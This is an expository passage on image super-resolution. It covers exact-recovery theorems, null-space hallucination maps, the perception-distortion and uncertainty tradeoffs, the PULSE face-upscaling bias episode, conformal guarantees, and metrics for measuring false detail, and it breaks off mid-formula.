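Mathematicians have proved that exact recovery is possible for one class of scenes. *A mathematical theory of super-resolution and two-point resolution* (2022) credits the first theory of this kind to Donoho in 1992. The best-known theorem is in Emmanuel Candès and Carlos Fernandez-Granda's *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*. Their scene is dark except for isolated points, like stars. Point j has position t_j, between 0 and 1, and brightness a_j.

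One can write any such scene as a sum of waves, and a lens passes only the coarse ones. If f_c is the highest frequency that gets through, the measurement consists of the numbers

y(k) = Σ a_j · e^(−2πi k t_j), for whole numbers k from −f_c to f_c

Many scenes fit these numbers, including ones with no points. Candès and Fernandez-Granda choose the scene with the smallest total absolute brightness, which is Σ|a_j| for a scene made of points. They prove that this is exactly the true scene if neighbouring points are at least 2/f_c apart, which is twice the wavelength of the finest wave the lens passes. The method does not require the number of points in advance, and it recovers faint points correctly even when the blur from bright neighbours hides them completely.

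The proof assumes that the scene consists of points, that there is no noise, that the effect of the lens is known exactly, and that f_c is at least 128. With f_c = 128, the camera records 257 numbers and the method can locate 64 evenly spaced points. No method could locate more than 128 points from that many numbers. For a two-dimensional picture, the required spacing is 2.38/f_c. *Super-Resolution of Point Sources via Convex Programming* (2015) later reduced the required spacing in one dimension to 1.26/f_c, for f_c of at least 1,000. That spacing can't be reduced much further, because the same paper shows two entirely different sets of points, each spaced slightly less than 1/f_c apart, that look nearly the same through the lens.

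So the theorem lets us recover the exact positions of points that were already fairly far apart, but not of points that are close together. Candès and Fernandez-Granda give an example with 48 neighbouring positions on a grid four times finer than the lens resolves. Some patterns of brightness on those positions are almost entirely in the null space. The part that reaches the camera is about 10⁶⁷ times smaller than the pattern, so any noise would hide it.

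Noise also limits the favourable case. If the points are far enough apart, the error is at most

C · SRF² · δ

where δ is the size of the noise, C is a constant, and SRF, the super-resolution factor, is how many times finer the output grid is than the recorded one. Asking for eight times the resolution instead of twice therefore raises the bound 16-fold. If points may crowd together in groups of up to ℓ, Donoho's analysis gives a much steeper growth, of order SRF^(2ℓ+1), which for groups of three is the seventh power.

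In theory, it helps that light cannot be negative. Earlier theorems show that k points of positive brightness can be recovered from 2k + 1 of the recorded numbers, however close together the points are, but again only without noise. Candès and Fernandez-Granda also extend their result to one-dimensional scenes made of flat stretches with sharp steps between them, if the steps are far enough apart. A night sky is close to what these theorems assume, but a face or a street has fine detail nearly everywhere, so an upscaler for photographs has to rely on a learned prior, which has no such proof.

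### Splitting an error in two

When a learned prior introduces an error, part of the error may show up in the measurement and part may not. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) separate the two parts in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* by splitting the error the same way an image can be split. For the strip's camera, the measured part of an error is its average over each pair of pixels, and the null-space part is what remains.

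| Truth | Output | Error | Measured part | Null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | (1, 3/4, 1/4, 0) | (0, −1/4, 1/4, 0) | (−1/8, −1/8, 1/8, 1/8) | (1/8, −1/8, 1/8, −1/8) |
| 1001 | 0110 | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |

The upper row shows the soft edge from linear interpolation. Anyone with the measurement can compute the measured part of its error, and back-projection removes that part. The lower row shows the false bar. Its error lies entirely in the null space, so computing it requires the true scene.

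Bhadra and colleagues turn each part into a picture they call a hallucination map, with two adjustments. First, details whose trace in the measurement is too weak to survive noise can count as part of the null space, like the dot on the wall. Second, the null-space map is zero wherever the output adds nothing to what the camera recorded. Flat grey therefore contains no null-space hallucinations, even though it is wrong about every pixel, because it omits detail rather than inventing it.

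Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated brain scans. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies instead of pixels, and it can finish sooner by skipping some of them. The skipped frequencies form the null space. The simulated scanner kept one in three frequencies. A neural network trained on 2,500 scans of adults filled in the rest, and two methods that use no training images did the same for comparison. The researchers then scored how similar each method's output was to the original within the regions that its null-space map had marked as suspect, with 1 as a perfect match.

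On 69 new adult scans, the network's median score was 0.84, while the other two methods reached 0.71 and 0.73. On 69 scans from a study of children with epilepsy, made on different scanners, the network's score fell to 0.75, and the others scored 0.73 and 0.76. Its advantage had come from the test scans' resemblance to its training scans. In the children's scans, it also produced some distinct false structures that the other methods did not.

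One false structure in the adult scans appeared with all three methods. It came from an error in the simulated scanner's signal, and the null-space map correctly left it out. An ordinary map of the differences between output and original would not have separated it from the errors caused by the prior. Both maps require the original, so they can be used to test an upscaler but not to check a picture whose original is unavailable.

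### How large a false detail can be

It is still possible to work out in advance how bad the invisible errors can get. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, start from the feasible set of a measurement y,

F_y = {x in M₁ : f(x) + e = y for some noise e smaller than ε}

where M₁ is the collection of realistic scenes, f is the forward model without noise and ε is the noise level. The diameter of a feasible set is the distance between its two most different members. The largest diameter that any measurement can have is the worst-case kernel size ("kernel" is another word for null space).

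The distance between two strips is the number of pixels where they differ. If all six patterns are allowed, 0110 and 1001 give the same measurement but differ in all 4 pixels, so the worst-case kernel size is 4. If only the three bars are allowed, it is 0. Noise makes some bars ambiguous again. If each reading can be off by slightly more than 1/4, the readings (3/4, 1/4) fit both 1100 and 0110, and the worst-case kernel size for bars rises to 2.

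Iagaru and colleagues define a hallucination as "detail transfer". Suppose the true scene x lacks a detail d, and x + d would also be realistic. An upscaler transfers d if, over some range of noise, its outputs stay close to x + d and away from x, and at least one output is exactly x + d. The false bar is an example, with x = 1001 and d = (−1, 1, 1, −1).

If the upscaler is consistent, the shrunken versions of x and x + d can differ by at most 2ε, because each lies within ε of the same measurement. Iagaru and colleagues also prove that, for realistic and consistent outputs, transferring a detail onto x amounts to being very accurate on x + d. An upscaler that always gets 0110 right must therefore get 1001 wrong. This equivalence makes it possible to find hallucinations without the original, by looking for scenes that the upscaler reproduces very accurately even though another realistic scene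 has nearly the same measurement.

The worst-case kernel size is an upper bound on such errors. If an output is realistic and consistent, it belongs to the same feasible set as the truth, so the two cannot be further apart than the set's diameter. This argument applies only if the truth is in M₁, the assumed class of scenes. Without noise, the upscaler for bars has an upper bound of 0, but it still gets every pixel of 1001 wrong because 1001 is not a bar.

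If two scenes a distance D apart share a measurement, any output must be at least D/2 from one of them. On the strip, flat grey reaches this limit, at a distance of 2 from each of the four candidates, but it is not a realistic strip. Iagaru and colleagues prove that, for every size below half the diameter, an upscaler that always outputs one realistic and consistent scene will transfer a false detail of that size for at least one possible truth. They call such details small, but they can be large when the feasible set is large. They prove the same for upscalers whose realistic output barely changes when the noise changes, so training on noisy examples to make the output steadier does not protect against false details.

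An upscaled photograph may contain no false detail, because the scene the upscaler produces may happen to be the true one. An upscaler can also avoid false detail by showing a wide range of possible scenes or by returning a blur. Otherwise, avoiding it requires narrowing the set of scenes that could have produced the original image, using either a better measurement or true knowledge that rules some of them out.

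### Digits, buildings and a cyst

Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They blurred the 28-by-28-pixel pictures, shrank them to 12 by 12, and trained the same type of network three times, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. These levels are low compared with the brightness of a digit, but the most similar shrunken pictures are only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. They also left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set.

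Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly and hallucinated nothing, even on digits it had not been trained on. No two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same picture, so the worst-case kernel size was zero. With noise, the network produced some false digits, which were more common and more serious at a noise level of 0.6 than at 0.3.

In one case the network trained at 0.6 turned a 4 into a clean 9 that was consistent with the input. Iagaru and colleagues then shrank this 9 and had the network enlarge it 50 times, with fresh noise each time. Every result was a good 9, so the network was reliable on 9s even though it had got the 4 wrong, as the theory predicts. The lack of 4s in the training set cannot be the whole explanation, since the noiseless network restored 4s without having seen any. Noise also made the small picture ambiguous, so the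 network relied on its prior, which included 9s but not 4s.

The satellite experiment used images from Sentinel-2, a European Earth observation mission, and a diffusion upscaler that sharpens them from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. Iagaru and colleagues tested whether a particular detail could be false by taking an alternative detail, removing everything in it that the satellite would have recorded, and pasting what remained into the high-resolution image. If the result still looks realistic, the satellite image cannot be used to tell which version is correct.

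In one image, researchers replaced buildings in good condition with buildings in poor condition. The edited image looked realistic and shrank to almost the same low-resolution picture, so no upscaler could tell the buildings' condition from that picture alone. In another image, they tried to remove a group of houses but could only blur them, because the houses left a clear trace in the low-resolution picture. If an upscaler shows houses there and its output shrinks back to that picture, one can trust that the houses are real. A single upscaled image can therefore contain both reliable and arbitrary details, and they may look equally sharp.

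The pasting test needs a person to choose the details. Iagaru and colleagues automated the search by cutting 179 pairs of images into more than 160,000 patches, each covering 40 by 40 metres of ground. For each low-resolution patch, they looked for the two most different high-resolution patches that fitted it. Some of the alternatives are odd, such as farmland in the middle of a forest, because the search ignores what surrounds each patch. The upscaler's worst error on a patch was typically close to half the diameter, the smallest it could be. The upscaler seems to have stayed near the middle of the feasible set and given up some sharpness, even though it was a generative model.

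The true diameters may be larger, because a finite collection of patches can miss the pair that is furthest apart. For the same reason, the result of zero for noiseless digits applies only to the collection tested, not to all possible handwriting.

A reconstruction can also be false by leaving something out. Iagaru and colleagues took a brain scan with only a fraction of the usual measurements and pasted in a cyst from another patient, again without the part that the scanner would have recorded. The scan with the cyst looked realistic, but the network's reconstruction did not show the cyst. A radiologist who saw only the reconstruction would have had no sign that anything was missing.

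### Many faces for one blur

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) looks for realistic faces that shrink to a given small picture, rather than trying to restore the original face. It uses Nvidia's StyleGAN, a generator that turns lists of random numbers into photographs of imaginary people. PULSE starts with a random face. In each of 100 steps, it shrinks the face, compares the result with the small picture, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, while keeping them in a range where StyleGAN's faces look real. The search takes about five seconds.

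PULSE can enlarge a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 1024 by 1024, so each input pixel becomes 4,096 output pixels. Duke Today's *Artificial intelligence makes blurry faces look more than 60 times sharper* (2020) described how pores, wrinkles and wisps of hair became "crisp and clear". But a different random start produces a different face, and Menon and colleagues show several visibly different people who all shrink to the same picture. In a test at eightfold enlargement, 40 raters scored the quality of PULSE's faces at 3.60 out of 5, close to the 3.74 for real photographs. The faces' pixel accuracy was 22.0 decibels, worse than the 23.4 for plain bicubic interpolation.

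In June 2020 a pixelated picture of Barack Obama spread online next to the output of Face Depixelizer, a tool based on PULSE. The output showed a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) treated the image as evidence of deep-rooted bias in AI research. According to Vice's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI's racial bias problem*, people shared other cases in which the tool got the faces of people of colour wrong.

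The developers replied to Vice that PULSE has no training set and only searches through the faces StyleGAN can generate. Nvidia's researchers had trained StyleGAN on photographs from Flickr. The Register reported that Menon and Damian had not noticed the bias because they had tested PULSE on a different collection, CelebA HQ. Almost 90 percent of the celebrities in that collection are white.

Menon and colleagues then added a section on bias to their paper and tested several explanations. One was that PULSE failed more often to find a match for people of colour. The first public version of the code returned its last attempt even when it did not fit the input, so some of the faces people shared may have failed the consistency check. On a more balanced collection, with 100 faces per group, PULSE found a match for 79 percent of Black faces, 83 percent of white faces and 90 percent of Latino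 faces. These differences are too small to explain the pattern, and they are in the wrong order. Widening the search and adding more random starts made no difference.

That left StyleGAN, whose generated faces were about 73 percent white and 10 percent Black, according to a study by Salminen and colleagues that Menon and colleagues cite. As with the lopsided training set for the strip, the result is usually the most common kind of match.

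A balanced generator would help with part of the problem. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) tested PULSE with a generator trained on animal faces, half of them cats. PULSE then appeared to meet all three of the paper's fairness criteria, except when the input was a single pixel. But a method can be fair between groups and still be inaccurate about an individual. A perfectly balanced PULSE might have turned the pixelated Obama into a Black man, but the face would very probably not have been Obama's.

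Menon and colleagues make the same point in the model card they added to the paper, a summary of what the program is for. They describe the version for faces as purely an art project and warn that "It will not help identify or reconstruct the original image." PULSE shows that many imaginary faces fit a blurred picture, but not how many faces on a short list would, so it doesn't support their further claim that face recognition from blurry images is impossible. If only ten people had a key to the room, and their portraits still look clearly different when shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, a picture that size may be enough to tell which of them was there. As with the bar on the strip, the answer then depends on the list being right. If the picture shows an eleventh person who had a key, the best match will be someone innocent.

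## Why realistic output means larger errors

When several scenes could have produced the same low-resolution image, an upscaler has to average them or pick one. Picking one gives a realistic image, which averaging does not, but the expected error is larger.

On the strip with measurement (1/2, 1/2), the possible scenes are 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. Flat grey is off by 1/2 at every pixel whichever scene is true, so its total squared error is 4 × 1/4 = 1. A random pick from the four scenes matches the true one exactly in one case out of four, differs at two pixels in two cases, and differs at all four in one. Its expected squared error is (0 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2, twice that of flat grey, even though flat grey never matches the true scene.

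The results change if 0110 makes up 70 percent of the ambiguous strips:

| Output | Error, equal proportions | Fully right | Error, 0110 at 70 percent | Fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the possible scenes | 1 | never | 0.64 | never |
| Random pick from the posterior | 2 | 25% | 1.28 | 52% |
| 0110 every time | 2 | 25% | 0.80 | 70% |

With equal proportions, always outputting 0110 costs as much as picking at random, so the randomness is not what doubles the error. The expected squared error of any output computed from the measurement has two parts:

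E‖X − X̂‖² = E‖X − X*‖² + E‖X* − X̂‖²

Here X̂ is the output and X* is the average of the possible scenes. The first term is the error of the average, which no upscaler can avoid. The second is the squared distance between the output and the average. In the strip example, the average is flat grey, and every sharp strip is at squared distance 1 from it, so outputting any sharp strip adds 1 to the error.

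An image with a larger error can be more useful. Someone who has to name a digit can do little with a blur halfway between 0 and 8, and may prefer to see the most probable digit.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that some tradeoff between realism and accuracy exists whenever the original cannot be recovered exactly. They define distortion as the average difference between output and original, E[Δ(X, X̂)], where Δ can be squared error or another measure. They define perceptual quality as the distance between two distributions, d(p_X, p_X̂), where p_X describes real images and p_X̂ describes outputs. This distance does not depend on whether each output resembles its own original, so an upscaler that ignored its input and returned random photographs would have perfect perceptual quality.

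The definition comes from a test in which an observer sees one image, real or upscaled with equal probability, and has to say which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability

1/2 + 1/2 · d_TV(p_X, p_X̂)

where d_TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical collections and 1 for collections with nothing in common. If the ambiguous strips are equally common, this observer always recognises flat grey and can only guess when shown random picks. Against an upscaler that outputs 0110 every time, the observer answers "upscaled" whenever 0110 appears and is right 87.5 percent of the time. Each output is a perfectly good strip, but the collection has too many of them.

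The perception-distortion function gives the best perceptual quality possible at a given level of distortion D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

A lower P means more realistic output. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D grows and that, for most common choices of d, it is convex. P(D) never rises because every upscaler allowed under a smaller error limit is still allowed under a larger one. For those choices of d, it is convex because using a coin toss to choose between two upscalers gives the average of their distortions, and a distance from the real images that is at most the average of their distances. For example, tossing a coin between flat grey and a random pick gives an expected error of 1.5, and the best observer is right 75 percent of the time.

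No network, however large, can get below this curve. An upscaler that is still above it can improve in both realism and accuracy, which is why newer programs can outperform older ones on both.

Blau and Michaeli also show that perfect realism never requires more than double the minimum expected squared error, a loss of 3 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio. Given the measurement, the true scene and a random pick from the posterior are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared distance between them is twice the variance. The variance is the expected squared error of the posterior average, which is the minimum.

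Blau and Michaeli show that changing the measure of error does not reliably avoid the conflict, because no measure gives realistic results in every setting when an upscaler minimises it. One of their examples counts each output as either right or wrong, so the best choice is the single most probable original. They mixed 54,000 images of handwritten digits with 5,400 blank images, added noise, and computed the most probable original for each noisy image. As the noise increased, more of the answers were blank. One in eleven of the originals was blank, while each digit image was only one in 59,400, so a blank was often the most probable single original even when the noisy image probably contained some digit.

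They then compared 16 upscaling programs at fourfold enlargement on BSD100, a standard set of test photographs. No program was both highly accurate and highly realistic. The most realistic programs had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or about double the squared error, as the bound suggests. The tradeoff was usually milder for measures that compare the content of images instead of their pixels. This helps with grass, where few people care about the position of each blade, but less with a number plate, where a small change of shape can produce a different character.

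Recent work still shows a conflict between realism and accuracy. In tests of *SpatialSR* (2026), an upscaler for satellite images, increasing the weight on one part of the training objective steadily raised a combined perceptual score and lowered pixel accuracy. Some components of that score compare the output with the original, so it doesn't measure realism alone. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) notes that the blurred average has a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio than any sharp image.

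### When realism costs less than double

Double is an upper limit, and the actual price can be lower. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived it exactly for squared error:

D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))²

D(P) is the smallest error possible at realism level P, and D* is the error of the average. Distance between collections now means the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square change that would turn one collection into the other. P* is this distance between the averages and the real images.

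For the ambiguous strips alone, D* and P* are both 1, so the error rises from 1 for flat grey to 2 for perfect realism. Halfway, at P = 1/2, it is only 1.25. A little sharpening adds almost no error, and the last steps towards realism add the most. Freirich and colleagues prove that blending the two extremes pixel by pixel gives the lowest error at every level of realism in between. The halfway blend of flat grey and 0110 is (1/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1/4).

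Realistic output can have less than double the error of the posterior average when the measurement is informative but inconclusive. Suppose that a pixel is dark (0) in half of all scenes and bright (1) in the rest, and that a noisy reading gives the right value 70 percent of the time. The posterior average is then 0.3 or 0.7, with an expected squared error of 0.21. A random pick from the posterior has an error of 0.42. An upscaler that outputs the reading itself has an error of only 0.30, and its outputs are dark half of the time and bright half of the time, like real pixels. The formula gives the same error, since P* is 0.3 and 0.21 + 0.3² = 0.30.

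So an upscaler can often reduce its error without making its outputs, taken together, look any less real. It can't do this on the noiseless strip, because the camera determines the pair averages completely and provides no information about the rest. Freirich and colleagues find that the factor is exactly two in such cases, which they think are rare among real photographs.

*Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) turned the theory into a working program. One network estimates the average, and a second moves that blurred estimate towards the nearest realistic images. On a standard test of damaged celebrity portraits, the program had the highest peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11 methods, 26.4 decibels, which still means a typical error of about 12 brightness levels out of 256. It also had the best score on a common measure of how realistic a collection of images is.

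Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, prove that, for measurements without noise, only random samples from the posterior are both perfectly realistic as a collection and perfectly consistent with the data. Such samples have exactly double the minimum error, so an upscaler with lower error must sometimes contradict the camera's measurements or fall short of perfect realism. In practice, as *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (2022) argues, programs designed to draw such samples only approximate them, and most likely compromise on either consistency or realism.

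By the same theorem, a consistent upscaler with no random input cannot be perfectly realistic when several scenes fit the input. Some come close, and the 2022 experiments suggest that they do so by changing their output sharply when the input changes slightly, which is the only way to cover the variety of real images with one output per input. As a result, two nearly identical video frames might come out with different details.

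Developers increasingly let users choose the balance between accuracy and realism. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) trained one network with a setting that moves its output from the average of the possible images to a sharp image. They proved that every position of the setting is optimal for a simple bell-curve model, and found similar behaviour on photographs of faces.

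### The uncertainty-perception tradeoff

Cohen and colleagues ask how unpredictable the errors become as the output gets more realistic. They take entropy power, the measure of spread behind their inherent uncertainty N(X | Y), apply it to the error X̂ − X, and look for the smallest value at each level of realism:

U(P) = min N(X̂ − X | Y), subject to D_v(X, X̂ | Y) ≤ P

The divergence D_v is zero only when two distributions are the same. U(P) is provably never below the inherent uncertainty, and at perfect realism (P = 0) it is at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

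The main step is the entropy power inequality, which states that the entropy power of a sum of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Given the measurement, the output and the true scene are independent, so the entropy power of their difference is at least the output's plus the scene's. A perfectly realistic output has the same entropy power as the scene, so this lower bound is 2N(X | Y). The difference has exactly this entropy power for bell-curve distributions and can have more for others.

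Their simplest example is again the single brightness value of variance 1, recorded with noise of variance σ². The upscaler outputs the average of the possible values plus some random noise of its own. Cohen and colleagues give the formula

U(P) = σ²/(1 + σ²) · [1 + (P + 1 − √((P + 1)² − 1))²]

If σ² = 1, the bracket is 2 at P = 0, so U is 1.0. As P becomes large, U approaches the inherent uncertainty of 0.5. At P = 1 the bracket is 1 + (2 − √3)², or about 1.07, so U is about 0.54. This last value needs a correction because the derivation measures realism with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence but uses standard deviations where that divergence has variances. With variances, U(1) is about 0.63, and the values at P = 0 and at large P stay the same.

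The result depends on a stricter definition of realism than Blau and Michaeli's. Their observer sees only the output, while Cohen and colleagues imagine one who also sees the small image. For every measurement, the outputs must therefore be distributed like the scenes that could have produced it. In the same example with σ² = 1, an upscaler could divide each measurement by √2. Its outputs would then have variance 1, like real brightness values, and an average squared error of 0.59. This upscaler passes Blau and Michaeli's test perfectly but fails the stricter one, because it always returns the same output for a given measurement, although the true brightness varies.

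This upscaler also shows that "uncertainty" here measures how spread out the error is, not how large it is. Once the measurement is known, dividing by √2 only shifts the error by a fixed amount, so the entropy power stays at 0.5. Similarly, an upscaler that always outputs 0110 adds no spread, even on strips where it is always wrong. An upscaler can therefore have low uncertainty in this sense and still hallucinate. Cohen and colleagues do connect uncertainty to error for unbiased upscalers, whose average squared error per pixel is at least as large as their uncertainty.

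They also find that the tradeoff becomes more severe in images with more pixels. Their general bound multiplies inherent uncertainty by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends only on P/d, where d is the number of values in the image. With P = 1, the factor is about 1.04 for a single value and 1.75 for a hundred. Part of this increase occurs because the same total divergence, spread over more pixels, allows less deviation in each.

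Cohen and colleagues enlarged the BSD100 photographs fourfold with regression, adversarial and diffusion upscalers. Because entropy itself is hard to estimate for whole images, they estimated an upper bound on the uncertainty from the covariance of the errors. They scored realism with three programs that rate images automatically. No upscaler combined low uncertainty with high realism, and among the best ones, modest gains in realism came with large increases in uncertainty. Upscalers with higher uncertainty also made larger errors. The same pattern appeared when they estimated entropy directly on patches of nine by nine pixels, and in experiments on filling in missing parts of images.

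These experiments support the tradeoff as a practical pattern more than they test the theorem. At least some of the rating programs score an output without using the small image, so they measure something closer to Blau and Michaeli's realism than to the stricter kind. *CHEM* (2025) points out that the measure also describes a whole upscaler and cannot show which part of a particular picture is doubtful.

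### Showing several pictures

An upscaler that can show several pictures could display all four candidates for the ambiguous strip instead of a blur or a single guess.

In *Explorable Super Resolution*, Bahat and Michaeli (2019) built a tool that lets the user change the direction of a texture, draw on the picture, or push a region towards a chosen pattern. The program then looks for a realistic image that matches the edit. It enforces data consistency after every change, so every version still fits the same small image. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Tools Making Images Look Better* describes a blurry greyish shirt that the tool could turn into one with vertical stripes, horizontal stripes or checks, all equally plausible.

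In an upscaled image of a car's number plate, ESRGAN, a well-known adversarial upscaler, made a digit that was really a 1 look most like a 0. Bahat and Michaeli tried to force each digit from 0 to 9 into that position. The results for 0, 1 and 8 had only minor flaws, which makes those three about equally likely. If all ten digits were equally likely beforehand, narrowing them to three provides about 1.7 bits of information and leaves 1.6 bits of uncertainty. ESRGAN's single sharp picture didn't show that uncertainty, and anyone who trusted it would have read the wrong number.

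Bahat and Michaeli suggest the same test for medicine. In a small X-ray of a shoulder, they tried to move a bone into the position typical of a torn tendon. Doing so produced visible flaws in the picture, so they judged the injury unlikely. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the flaws may mean only that the network was trained on too few such injuries to draw one well, not that the X-ray is inconsistent with the injury.

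Many uses do not need this much care. Nvidia's upscaler, for example, sharpens streaming video for viewers, and Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro told Quanta Magazine, "The model is hallucinating. It's all a guess." A viewer isn't harmed if the leaves on a tree are wrong, but an error could mislead an investigator reading a number plate from the same video.

### Uncertainty maps and guarantees

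Looking through dozens of pictures takes time, so some programs summarise the differences in a map that marks where the outputs disagree. For the ambiguous strip, such a map would mark all four pixels but wouldn't show that exactly one pixel in each pair is bright, because it treats every pixel separately. Cohen and colleagues mention a method that accounts for relations between pixels.

A map of how much the outputs differ also has to be calibrated, because where they differ by ten brightness levels, the actual error may be five levels or fifty. *ResMatching* (2025), which presents a microscopy upscaler, compared the spread of the outputs with their true errors and found that the two agreed closely after a linear rescaling. A laboratory that can make sharp reference images of similar samples can check its own upscaler the same way.

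Conformal methods turn such a comparison into a guarantee. The user runs the upscaler on images with known originals, measures its errors, and sets a margin wide enough to cover, say, 90 percent of these cases. If a new image comes from the same source, the margin has about a 90 percent chance of covering the truth, however the upscaler works. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025) presents a method that needs only a handful of sharp images that were not in the training set and works even when the upscaler is available only through an online service.

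The guarantee is an average over images. If a third of all strips are unambiguous and the program always gets those right, it can meet a 90 percent target while covering only 85 percent of the ambiguous ones. Users with ambiguous strips therefore get less than the stated figure, though they need the guarantee most.

It also requires test images that resemble the new one. Suppose that 0110 makes up 70 percent of the ambiguous test strips and the other three patterns 10 percent each. To cover 90 percent, the program can list 0110, 0101 and 1010 and leave out 1001. If 70 percent of the strips in actual use are 1001, the same list contains the truth only 30 percent of the time. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees* reports some robustness when its assumptions fail, but no method can be calibrated for a kind of scene that nobody has tested.

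### When all the outputs agree

A detail that appears in every output can still be wrong. Agreement between outputs shows that the upscaler's learned posterior is narrow, but it may be narrow because of the measurement or because of the prior. If 99 percent of the ambiguous strips in the training collection are 0110, the upscaler will return 0110 in about 99 of 100 runs. If the real strip is 1001, those runs get every pixel wrong and still fit the measurement.

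Outputs can also agree because of a training fault called mode collapse, in which a network learns to ignore its random input. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues trained an adversarial network to fill in missing parts of faces and gave it random numbers so that it could vary its answers. It produced almost the same face every time, although many different faces would have fitted. Training it to resist small changes in the input restored much of the variety without making the faces less realistic. The incomplete images contained the same information as before, so the earlier agreement had come from the network.

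Less extreme cases are harder to notice. When Bahat and Michaeli generated 50 versions of each BSD100 photograph, the pixel values had a standard deviation of 7.2 across versions, while the root-mean-square error against the originals was 18.2. If the versions had been random samples from the posterior, the error should have been about √2 times the standard deviation, or roughly 10. Their test varied the random input in only a simple way, which probably explains part of the gap. A user who took the spread between versions as the likely error would still have greatly underestimated the actual error.

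Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret than agreement. If one run shows a 0 and another an 8, and both look realistic and shrink back to the same small image, the digit can't be determined from that image alone. If every run shows a 0, the user still has to check whether a realistic 8 would shrink to the same image before ruling it out.

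## Experiments that compare upscaled images with the originals

Researchers who have the original image can check an upscaler's details directly. They usually shrink a sharp photograph, often to a quarter of its width and height, run the upscaler on the small version, and compare the output with the original.

Comparing an upscaled image with the original shows which details are true, but not whether the upscaler recovered or guessed them. An upscaler that outputs 0110 for every ambiguous strip matches the original whenever the original is 0110. The guessing can be detected only over many images, when some of the guesses are wrong.

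### What the usual scores measure

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two images. For brightness levels from 0 to 255, the formula is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images through a small window that slides over both. At each position it compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark, then averages the results over the whole image. A perfect match scores 1. Suppose the true strip of four pixels is 1001 and a single window covers it. The output 0110 has the right brightness and contrast but the opposite pattern, so it scores about −1, while flat grey scores about 0. PSNR also ranks flat grey above 0110.

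LPIPS runs both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects, and compares the network's internal responses instead of the pixels. It gives a smaller penalty than a pixel comparison does when a texture looks right but is slightly out of place. No-reference scores, such as MUSIQ, estimate how good a picture looks without using the original. They come from networks trained on people's ratings of photographs. Such a score would rate 0110 highly whatever the true strip was.

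Averaging over a whole image hides small errors. If an upscaler restores a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels with a PSNR of 24 decibels, the MSE is about 259. Turning an 8 on a distant sign into a 3 might change 20 pixels by 150 levels each. That adds 20 × 150² / 512², or about 1.7, to the MSE and lowers the PSNR by 0.03 decibels. The average scores of two competing upscalers often differ by ten times as much.

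Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres from a brain scan also changes the PSNR by about 0.03 decibels.

Feathers drawn on a stone cover far more pixels than a digit does, but PSNR still can't reliably distinguish them from convincing stone grain with every grain in the wrong place. The misplaced grain differs from the original about as much as feathers of similar contrast do, and both score lower than a blur. A no-reference score may even rise, because the feathers are sharp.

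### Measuring false detail directly

Since 2025, three groups have tried to measure changed content directly. In July 2025, *Hallucination Score* proposed using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, as a judge. The model receives the small input, the upscaled output and the original, then gives a score from 1 (severe false content) to 5 (none) with a written reason. It is instructed not to count blur.

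To check GPT-4o's scores, 11 people scored 276 outputs from three diffusion upscalers, PASD, SeeSR and StableSR. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human score was 0.54, where 1 means both ranked the images in the same order and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. This is only moderate agreement, but individual people differed from the average by about as much as GPT-4o did.

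In *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution*, Rocafort, Su and colleagues (2025) damaged and shrank photographs from a public collection, then enlarged them fourfold with the same three diffusion upscalers and two adversarial ones, BSRGAN and SwinIR. At least 12 people compared each of 723 outputs with its original and answered yes or no to whether the meaningful content had changed. For most outputs, nearly everyone gave the same answer. In the clearest cases, upscaling had turned a man on a quad bike into a parakeet and a bride into a rock.

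The third method breaks the judgement into small questions. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, have a vision-language model look at the original and write questions with short answers about its objects, text, colours, shapes and textures. The model then estimates how probable each answer is when it looks at the original and when it looks at the output. It repeats this with questions about the output, which can catch things that the upscaler added. The final score is F + R, with

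F = average of [ℓ(original) − ℓ(output)], over questions about the original

R = average of max(ℓ(output) − ℓ(original) − 0.5, 0), over questions about the output

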